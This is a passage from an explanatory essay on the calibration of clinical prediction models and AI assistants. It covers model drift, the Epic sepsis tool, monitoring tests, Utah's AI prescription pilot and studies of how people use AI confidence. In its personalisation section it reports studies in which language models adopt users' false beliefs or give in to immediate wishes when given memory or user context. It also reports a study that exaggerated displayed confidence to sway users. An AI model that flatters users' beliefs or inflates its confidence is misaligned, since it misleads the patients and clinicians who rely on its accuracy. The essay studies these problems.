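| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The ward system's intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. If that figure and the slope of 0.71 describe the same calibration line, a stated risk of 80% eventually corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%. An AUROC of 0.81 in the first six months would not have revealed the problem. Calibration usually worsens before ranking does, but the system that used scans is an exception, since its ranking had clearly begun to worsen in the same period.

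Kopanitsa also compared possible causes. Missing inputs and late data were associated with worse calibration in all or most of the systems, while changes in patients' demographics were weakly and inconsistently associated with it. For example, a model may receive fewer recent blood results because nurses now enter them later, even though the patients are much the same. These correlations come from a single organisation, so they don't show how common this is elsewhere.

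### The Epic sepsis model

Calibration can also fail when a model moves from one place to another. The best-known case is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released the tool in 2018. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021, it missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and had poor discrimination and calibration, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good.

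Some of this was due to different definitions of sepsis rather than decay. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. A probability of sepsis can be calibrated for one definition but not the other, so a buyer has to ask which one the percentage refers to.

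In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, even though both had adjusted the model beforehand. At those thresholds, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at Michigan and 25% at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

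### Checking before the outcomes arrive

To check calibration, a hospital has to wait for outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, the wait was one to three days for deterioration on the wards and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. For the veterans' score, the wait is at least 90 days.

Once outcomes come in, a hospital can check calibration repeatedly, but each check adds a chance of a false alarm. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that divides patients into risk groups and keeps four running totals for each, so a hospital can update it with every new patient. In simulations with ten groups, it detected a model with a slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. But a hospital that ran the test ten times at the usual 5% level, and acted on the first alarm, would get a false alarm 21% of the time. Using a 0.5% level for each of the ten checks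 reduced this to 3%. The totals also cover the whole period since the model went into use, so a month of poor calibration can go unnoticed if the model was well calibrated for the first year. Restarting the totals each month or quarter avoids this, but leaves fewer patients per test.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses a control chart, which keeps a running score of the evidence that forecasts have stopped matching outcomes and signals when that score crosses a limit.

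Hospitals can get an earlier warning from patient records, without waiting for outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. They ran earlier and newer records through a model and tested whether the distribution of its outputs differed between the two sets. With a moving 14-day window, the method detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Updating the model when the method detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. However, the study was a simulation on past records, and it measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, not its calibration.

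An alarm of this kind shows that the patients or their records look different, but it doesn't establish that the probabilities are wrong. It can also miss probabilities that are wrong. If a better treatment halves the death rate among patients who look exactly as before, the model's inputs and outputs will not change, so the alarm will not go off. A hospital can use such alarms to decide when to examine outcomes early, but it still needs the outcomes to check whether the probabilities are right.

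### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose a score gives each of 100 patients a 50% risk of deteriorating, and 50 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors see the score, treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 50 cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the score seems to have overstated the risk badly. If the hospital then recalibrates the score to 20%, doctors may stop giving the extra treatment, and 50 of the next 100 patients would deteriorate.

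Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). As doctors acted on more predictions and their treatment worked better, the model's measured performance fell, though its real ability to predict had not changed. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct alerts was off by about 65% of its true value.

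Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it is useless for decisions. If the outcome is as frequent as before in every group of patients, acting on the forecasts has not changed it. "Useless" is a little strong, since a hospital might use the model to stop giving a treatment that does nothing, which would spare patients the side effects without changing survival.

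Good results after deployment can also hide harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted, and its measured discrimination improves.

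The difficulty comes partly from not specifying what treatment a forecast assumes. A 50% risk without extra treatment differs from a 50% risk under whatever care the patient gets, and a doctor can use only the first to judge what treatment might prevent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment. These models are harder to check, because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

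A hospital could hide the score for a random group of patients and compare forecasts with outcomes in that group. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically doubtful once doctors depend on the score. They propose estimating how many outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back, which worked well in their simulations. But this method assumes that researchers have measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which no test can confirm. Low forecasts are easier to check, because if the model affects care only through its alerts, the outcomes of patients who set off no alert are still a fair test of those forecasts.

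### Recalibrating, retraining and withdrawing

The simplest way to recalibrate a model is to change only the intercept, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the example with 50% and 32%. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* adjusted a model of coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease this way, because the outcome occurred in 2.4% of patients in the Suzhou group and 9.7% in the Fuzhou group.

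Correcting the intercept is enough when the overall level of risk has changed but the inputs keep their relative importance. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020, found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death had changed significantly. Many of these changes offset each other, so the model as a whole had mostly shifted in level. In Kopanitsa's study, where the slopes were about 0.7, at least the slope needs correcting as well.

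Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the spread of telehealth. Retraining can update how the model relates each input to the outcome, but it needs more data, and the new model has to be validated again. Recent data are the most relevant but also the scarcest. Neither remedy would automatically fix the veterans' programme, which flags the top tenth of scores. Recalibration leaves the same people in the top tenth. When fewer veterans need hospital care, more of those flagged will be false positives, so the programme might do better to flag fewer people.

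The quickest response is to stop using the model. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). By premise 1, this is right only if the staff do better without the alerts than with them. If a miscalibrated score still ranks patients well, it may be worth hiding the percentages and using the ranking to decide whom to see first. A hospital may also withdraw a good model by mistake, because when staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted, the predictions look wrong.

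In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to update medical software may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could delay a needed correction. The manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The FDA reviews the plan with that application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. A plan for a sepsis model might allow a yearly refit to each hospital's data if the new version passes a stated calibration test.

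Other changes can still require a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). A narrow plan is easier for manufacturers to justify but may not cover the shift that occurs. A plan makes it easier to update a model, but someone still has to notice that the model needs updating.

### When the vendor replaces the model

When a chatbot runs on a company's own servers, the company can change the model even if the cases stay the same. The physician may use the same assistant in January and June but get answers from different models. A calibration test from January would then describe a model the physician is no longer using.

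A correction fitted to an old model can also make a new model's confidence less accurate. In the audit of financial questions, the correction for GPT-5.6-sol would have lowered Fable 5's average confidence from 94.5%, which was nearly accurate, to 75%. Those models come from different companies, but a company's newer model can also be worse calibrated than its predecessor, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was in the July test of stated confidence.

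Where the vendor allows it, a hospital can stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. It can also run both on the same cases, as four health systems did with Epic's sepsis models, where the old version kept producing scores in the background after the new one took over the alerts. For a chatbot, the hospital would need to keep a private, up-to-date set of questions with known answers and rerun it whenever the model changes. A small set will catch only large changes. With 200 answers given at 95% confidence, chance can move the share of right answers by about three percentage points in either direction. The test would probably reveal a fall to 85%, but it could easily miss a fall to 93%, even though that would mean 40% more wrong answers than at 95%.

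## Fitting advice to the person

Suppose the hospital has tested the current version of its assistant on recent cases, and 95% of its answers given with 95% confidence were right. The physician still has to decide about one patient, who may differ from the others in ways that affect the answer. Under premise 4, the 95% figure applies to this patient only if the case description includes the relevant facts about them. AI companies offer personalisation, which means adapting an output to information about the individual user or patient, and this may seem to solve the problem.

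### Three things called personalisation

An AI assistant can personalise its advice to an 85-year-old woman whose blood-pressure drug makes her dizzy in at least three ways. If it learns that her kidney function has fallen, a different recommendation may be right. If it learns that she fears a fall more than a stroke, the recommendation may change because she wants something different from the treatment. If it learns that she likes short, friendly replies, only the wording should change.

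In the comparison that premise 1 requires, facts about her health change the probabilities and her goals change the payoffs, so taking both into account can make the advice more reliable. Adapting the style changes neither, though it may help her understand the advice. But a system built to please her may also adapt what it presents as true, such as by agreeing that a drug she likes is harmless. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish a model's warmth and tone from its readiness to adopt the user's beliefs. They argue that a model would ideally adapt how it communicates and stay accurate whatever the user believes.

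That is difficult because people mix facts and opinions in the same sentence. "I've taken this for years, so I'm sure it's fine" contains a useful fact about her treatment and a conclusion that the assistant should check.

### Choosing a group for comparison

Suppose a treatment harms 10% of patients overall, but 2% of one half and 18% of the other. A system that tells every patient the risk is 10% is calibrated, like forecaster A in the kidney example, but wrong for both halves. Its estimate is five times the true risk for the first half and just over half the true risk for the second.

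Suppose the treatment gives each patient one unit of benefit and each case of harm takes away eight, so that treating is worthwhile below a risk of 12.5%. A clinic that forecasts a 10% risk for everyone treats all 1,000 patients and gains 1,000 − 800 = 200 units. If it instead forecasts 2% for half the patients and 18% for the other half, it treats only the low-risk half and gains 500 − 80 = 420. The Brier score improves only slightly, from 0.09 to about 0.084.

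The example also shows that premise 4 is too strict, just as premise 3 was. The system that gives everyone the same forecast is calibrated even though it lacks a fact that matters, because 10% is the correct average over the two possibilities. Calibration requires that *the description includes the facts that matter about the person, or the stated confidence allows for their absence.* The average must also be correct for the people whose information is missing. If 80% of the patients who leave the fact out belong to the high-risk half, their average risk is 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 2% = 14.8%, and a forecast of 10% leads the clinic to treat people it should not.

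One response is to compare each patient only with very similar patients, which requires deciding which similarities matter. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, defined by age, sex, kidney function, other drugs and so on, and each group has its own rate of harm. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist.

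Matching patients on more facts quickly leaves too few for reliable statistics. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups, so a database of 20,000 patients would have an average of about 20 in each. If two of those 20 suffered harm, the estimated risk is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 32%. That includes both 2% and 18%, so the physician can't tell whether the patient's risk is above or below the 12.5% threshold. Even 20 cases of harm among 200 similar patients would leave an interval of about 6% to 15%, which still includes the threshold.

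Conventional risk scores work around the shortage by assuming that facts combine in a simple way, for example that each one multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The score can then give a precise-looking figure for a combination of facts that hardly anyone in the data had. The figure's reliability depends on whether the assumption holds for that combination.

### Calibration for many groups at once

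Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a middle course in *Multicalibration* (2018). Someone first draws up a collection of groups, which may overlap, and the forecasts must then be calibrated within each of them. For every group $S$ in the collection and every forecast value $v$,

$$\big|\,P(\text{event} \mid \text{forecast} = v,\ \text{patient in } S) - v\,\big| \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The full definition also exempts a small share of each group, since a forecast that few members receive is hard to check.

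If a 70-year-old woman who takes a painkiller gets a forecast of 10%, then the event must happen to about 10% of the women, 10% of the people over 65 and 10% of the painkiller users who get that forecast. Checking this takes enough data on each group at each forecast level, but not on every combination of groups. In the earlier kidney example, where forecaster B gave 10% to 300 patients, this check would have shown that the real rate was 40% among the 50 who used painkillers.

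The method for producing such forecasts starts with any set of forecasts and looks for a group and a forecast value where the average is off by more than $\alpha$. It shifts those forecasts by the size of the error, then searches again. Each shift of $\delta$ lowers the mean squared error by $\delta^2$ times the share of patients affected. In the example with 2% and 18%, raising the forecast for the high-risk half from 10% to 18% lowers the mean squared error by 0.5 × 0.08² = 0.0032, and lowering the forecast for the other half to 2% reduces it by the same amount.

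The squared error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. If we tolerate errors of up to five percentage points and ignore any set of patients smaller than 1% of the total, each correction reduces the squared error by at least 0.000025. Starting from 0.09, that allows at most 3,600 corrections. Finding the next error may still be hard if there are very many groups.

Multicalibration gives no guarantee for groups outside the collection. Suppose half of a clinic's patients clear a drug from the body slowly and half quickly, and that half of each kind get a high dose and the rest a low dose. Slow clearers on the high dose get too much, and quick clearers on the low dose get too little to control their illness. The table gives the rate of harm.

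| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the drug slowly | 18% | 2% |
| Clears the drug quickly | 2% | 18% |

Every row and every column averages 10%, so a forecast of 10% for everyone is multicalibrated for slow clearers, quick clearers, patients on the high dose and patients on the low dose. Yet it is wrong for all four combinations of clearance speed and dose. Adding these combinations to the collection of groups would solve this, but the groups would be smaller and more data would be needed. If nobody recorded how fast patients clear the drug, the collection can't include groups based on clearance speed. Even a correct forecast of 18%, like any calibrated figure, describes a group rather than the individual patient.

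### Prescriptions without the health record

Utah has had to decide how much an AI system must know about a patient before it acts. Under a state pilot that began in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, and physicians check every renewal in the first stage. The system asks patients about their health and confirms the prescription in a national database of drugs dispensed by pharmacies. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to also require the patient's health record from an ordinary doctor.

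A health record can contain much that a pharmacy database lacks. The memorandum lists laboratory values, such as kidney results, and blood-pressure readings that might show a dose has become too strong. A record might also show a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy that the patient doesn't mention, or that a hospital stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active at the pharmacy.

The Office nevertheless decided against requiring the record, arguing that many renewals already happen without one. Most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and clinicians in ordinary practices approve queues of requests with little individual review. The pilot's drug list already excluded controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. A strict requirement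 would also shut out many people without a regular doctor, a group that one estimate put at 22% of Utah adults. Going without medication is also dangerous, and the memorandum cites an estimate of about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States associated with not taking drugs as prescribed.

The Office set out three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if the system could retrieve the health record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Option C would change nothing. The Office recommended Option B, under which the system must encourage patients to share their record or book the appointment, and must note why if they decline. The Office expected to learn from this what stops people from sharing records, and it counted the evidence the pilot would produce as a benefit.

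Premise 1 is that the system should be compared with what patients would otherwise get, but that differs between patients. Without the system, a patient who has no doctor may run out of tablets, while one whose doctor has five years of kidney results would get a slower but better-informed decision. The Office concedes that its comparison is "not a complete defense" of the pilot, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. It adds that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which the pilot covers. Option B leaves the choice to patients, and one expected reason for declining, according to the memorandum, is that they see no clinical need, which a patient with undetected kidney disease could easily say.

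Physicians had objected before the memorandum appeared. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill requires a fresh assessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that the system must ask about side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the drug still works, and must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. But patients can only report what they know, so their answers can't reveal a fall in kidney function they haven't noticed.

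In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that a prescription renewal may depend on new symptoms, laboratory results and changes in the patient's condition or goals. It opposed renewals without a physician's review until independent evidence shows that they are safe, and said that agreement between the AI system and reviewing physicians is not enough. They can agree on the wrong decision if, for example, neither has the patient's kidney results.

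Personal information also goes out of date. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith, who often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed. Access to a health record does not automatically solve this. If the system treats a normal kidney result from three years ago as current, that result may be more misleading than no result.

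The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did propose rules that address this for some drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would need current laboratory values on file and regular visits to a physician. Those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at about three months. These rules come close to Option A for those drugs, and they are hard to reconcile with the Office's argument that the list had already excluded the drugs for which a record matters most. But they sensibly require a fact when it could change the decision. Finding out which half a patient belongs to is worth some trouble when the halves' rates of harm are 2% and 18%, but not if they were 9% and 11%, because the clinic would then treat everyone anyway.

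### What people leave out

When an AI system has no record to consult, it depends on what people tell it. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a doctor or an AI chatbot would read them. The reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency, even among people who had the symptoms at the time. They were also shorter, averaging 229 characters against 256 for the doctor. The researchers suggest that people tell a machine less because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them.

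A gap of 27 characters is small, and most participants were imagining their symptoms. The average also doesn't show which details went missing. Leaving out the word "suddenly" from a report of a severe headache could matter more than leaving out two sentences about a runny nose.

People often don't know which details matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, describes users who ask for a diagnosis or treatment and only later mention relevant history. One person asked how to lower a lab value, then added that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 participants worried about leaving out something important. Four of the five participants over 65 used notes from earlier clinic visits to decide what to include.

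Existing patients also often leave their medical history out of messages because their physicians have it on file, according to *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, which examined 4,257 message records from cancer care. A chatbot that answers the same message has less information than the physician. When companies test chatbots on patients' messages, a wrong answer may therefore be due to missing history rather than poor medical knowledge.

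One remedy is for the system to ask the person for the details it lacks. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reviews trials of chatbots that take a patient's history before a consultation. In the largest trial it describes, with 2,069 patients analysed at two centres in China, specialists found the chatbot's reports more helpful than reports that gave only age and sex. This is a weak comparison, and the chatbot's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the trial doesn't show how much the fuller history itself helped. Another remedy is to give the system the person's medical records. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health has invited users to upload theirs since January 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians.

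### Whether more context makes advice more reliable

More personal information would improve advice if models used the relevant part and ignored the rest. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether they can. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to fall asleep to. The model had to decide whether to ignore the stored preference, take it into account or let it determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time (12% for GPT-5), though the prompt had told them to judge whether the preference applied. The preferences concerned everyday matters, and newer models may do better.

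Irrelevant chat history can also make a model answer factual questions incorrectly. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFQABench, a test with 1,000 questions and chat histories from 500 simulated or real user sessions. Half the questions can be answered only with the history, and the other half are factual questions whose answers don't depend on the user. A model shows the error if it answers a factual question correctly without the history but incorrectly with it.

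To test how this affects someone learning from a chatbot, the researchers had small language models play the learners and larger ones play the teachers. They picked 100 factual questions that the learner could not answer alone. The learner questioned the teacher until it judged that it could answer, then answered. Across eight learner-teacher pairings, the learners' accuracy was on average 10.5% lower when the teacher had the user's history (p = 0.016). But all the models were small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters. No person took part, and a human learner might notice an odd answer that a small model accepts.

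*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), which tests for misplaced personalisation, found larger effects. Giving models a memory of the user cut their scores by 26% to 61%. Part of that drop is automatic, because a model with no memory can't bring up personal details where they don't belong. The results on questions containing a false claim related to the user's profile are more telling. On a scale where 100 means full resistance to such claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89 without memory and between 56 and 62 with it.

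Kelley and Riedl obtained a different result in March 2026 with nine models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked about 1,000 multiple-choice questions in philosophy and law, and the simulated user stated a strong belief in a wrong answer. In one condition, the prompt also briefly described the user, including their age, education and personality. This description did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with the false belief on philosophy questions, or how often seven of the nine did on law questions. In the one significant change the paper reports, Mistral Small improved, agreeing 57% of the time instead of 68%.

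The user's opinion alone lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. With the description added, the drops were 15 and 16 points. The difference wasn't significant, but with about 500 questions per subject, an increase of a few points could go undetected.

These results are compatible because the experiments added different kinds of personal context. A personality sketch has no bearing on a law question and gives a model little to confuse with the answer. The histories and memories in the other two tests contained specific claims and interests, some close to the subject of the question. None of these experiments tested whether a relevant clinical fact, such as a kidney result, improves medical advice. They show that irrelevant or wrong personal context can do harm, which is a reason to select context carefully but not to withhold relevant facts.

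The description's effect also depended on the model's role. It made Kelley and Riedl's models more likely to question how the user had framed the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. The researchers also simulated people whose immediate wishes conflicted with a long-term goal, such as someone who wants to keep to a budget but also wants a reason to buy something. Over ten rounds of pushback, the one model tested increasingly gave in to the immediate wish. The description alone made no significant difference, but arguments drawn from the user's personal experience made the model give in more often. A system meant to serve a person's goals can therefore end up favoring their immediate wishes, and the user may welcome it.

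*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey, and the third's had no personal information from outside the current conversation. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful. The groups did not differ significantly in how fast these ratings rose, so most of the change came from repeated use.

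Personalisation also didn't make people accept impossible suggestions more often in a separate task about new uses for a household object. An exploratory analysis found that people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted somewhat more plausible suggestions. They also began sharing more personal information at a faster rate over the five days, which might help fill in facts the chatbot would otherwise lack. But the trial did not measure whether the advice was right. Participants rated even the chatbot without memory as more competent by the end of the week, so a user's growing sense that a system understands them is poor evidence that its advice has become more reliable.

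A physician can check how personal context affects an AI assistant's recommendation by asking the same question several times with only the clinical facts, and several times with the patient's full history and remarks added. If the recommendation consistently differs between the two versions, something in the added material caused the difference. A painkiller mentioned in an old note would justify the change, but the patient's remark that the tablets have never done any harm would not.

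## Whether people rely on AI correctly when its confidence is accurate

Suppose the 95% confidence of the physician's AI assistant is calibrated for patients like this one, the guideline it used is current, and it has the latest kidney results. The patient still benefits only if the physician makes a better decision because of the assistant. This requires the assistant to convey its confidence, and the physician to understand it, weigh it against their own judgement and act on the result.

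Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. An assistant may have an accurate internal probability but write a reply that sounds certain. A physician may take "fairly confident" to mean 60% when it means 90%. They may understand the 90% but stick to their first impression. Or they may change their mind but still renew the prescription out of habit.

### From the model's confidence to the user's

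*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the first two steps with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to the participants. Each participant read the model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

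The table shows how well the models' confidence and the users' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones when users read the models' ordinary explanations. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about their own errors, but little of it reached the users. Users also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. That choice of questions would not explain why users were so poor at telling which answers to doubt.

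Other participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they gave higher estimates when the phrase expressed more confidence. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate an assistant that expresses its confidence accurately. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

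People could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. Premise 1 would lead us to expect this, since low confidence in one source helps only if a better alternative exists. People in the experiment had to choose an answer on the spot, which ruled out most alternatives, whereas a patient who reads "I am not sure" can call a pharmacist. The models tested are also old, and a newer one might express uncertainty better without special instructions.

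### How people respond to labels and warnings

Many systems show their confidence separately from the answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

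On the eight puzzles where the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice. On the seven where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, accuracy rose by only two points.

Fregosi and colleagues also measured automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice. After wrong advice, the ratio of right answers people gave up to right answers they kept was 0.46 when the advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. Low confidence did harm when the advice was right, because people then usually kept their own wrong answers.

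The study calls the first group of puzzles "calibrated" and the second "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of many answers together. Every participant saw both groups, and both came from a system whose confidence labels were nearly useless overall. The experiment therefore compared cases where the label correctly indicated whether the answer was right with cases where it was misleading, not a calibrated system with an uncalibrated one. A well-calibrated system also gives some wrong answers with high confidence, and these results suggest that people will often accept them. Accepting high-confidence answers may still be the best policy if people can't tell which ones are wrong.

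Telling people about a system's weaknesses in advance might make them more careful. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 adults in the United Kingdom, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. Before the task, one group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a great deal.

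The choice of examples barely affected how closely people's ratings matched the AI's actual performance. Explaining the limitations changed ratings of individual cases compared with giving no examples, but only in some analyses. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants didn't know the true diagnoses and so couldn't learn when the AI had been wrong. The study measured ratings of trust and accuracy, not decisions about what to do with a suspicious mole.

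Warnings may work better when they directly mention errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that such warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's mistakes in a simulated diagnosis task with invented tissue samples.

### Two cases where inaccurate confidence helped

If people misuse accurate confidence figures, inaccurate ones might lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that inaccurate figures sometimes do improve decisions. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or whether a person had a high income. They answered first, then saw advice presented as an AI's and could change their answer. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which was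 roughly calibrated and more accurate than most individuals.

People changed their response only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these changes and used it to choose how far to exaggerate the advice. If $A$ is the log-odds of the recommended answer, the screen showed a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}}.$$

The adjustment never changes the recommended answer. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the confidence figure also stays the same. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, 60% becomes 80%, and no advice appears with less than 73% confidence.

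Fifty new people for each task then received either the original or the exaggerated advice, chosen at random. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy with the exaggerated advice was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

The exaggeration worked because it offset people's tendency to give the advice too little weight. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a painting is Baroque, the AI's estimate is 65%, and the person always moves halfway towards the advice. They end at 47.5% and reject the AI's answer. If the screen exaggerates the AI's estimate to 85%, they end at 57.5% and accept it. Accepting is right 65% of the time if the AI's original estimate is calibrated and the person's own view adds no information.

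The same exaggeration can harm someone who takes the figure literally. A physician who renews a prescription only when the assistant's confidence is above 90% would order a test if it showed an accurate 80%, but would renew if it showed an inflated 92%. Users who discover the inflation may also start to discount the figures, and the study did not test how people adapt over time. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

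*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) found a benefit from the opposite distortion. 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images, learning the right answer after each, then 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged images with no help.

The AI was about 94% accurate, but its original probabilities were too close to 50%. One group saw these probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for most images, and a third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". In the final test, only the group that had seen the original probabilities was better calibrated than at the start. The reliability term of its Brier score, which measures miscalibration, fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

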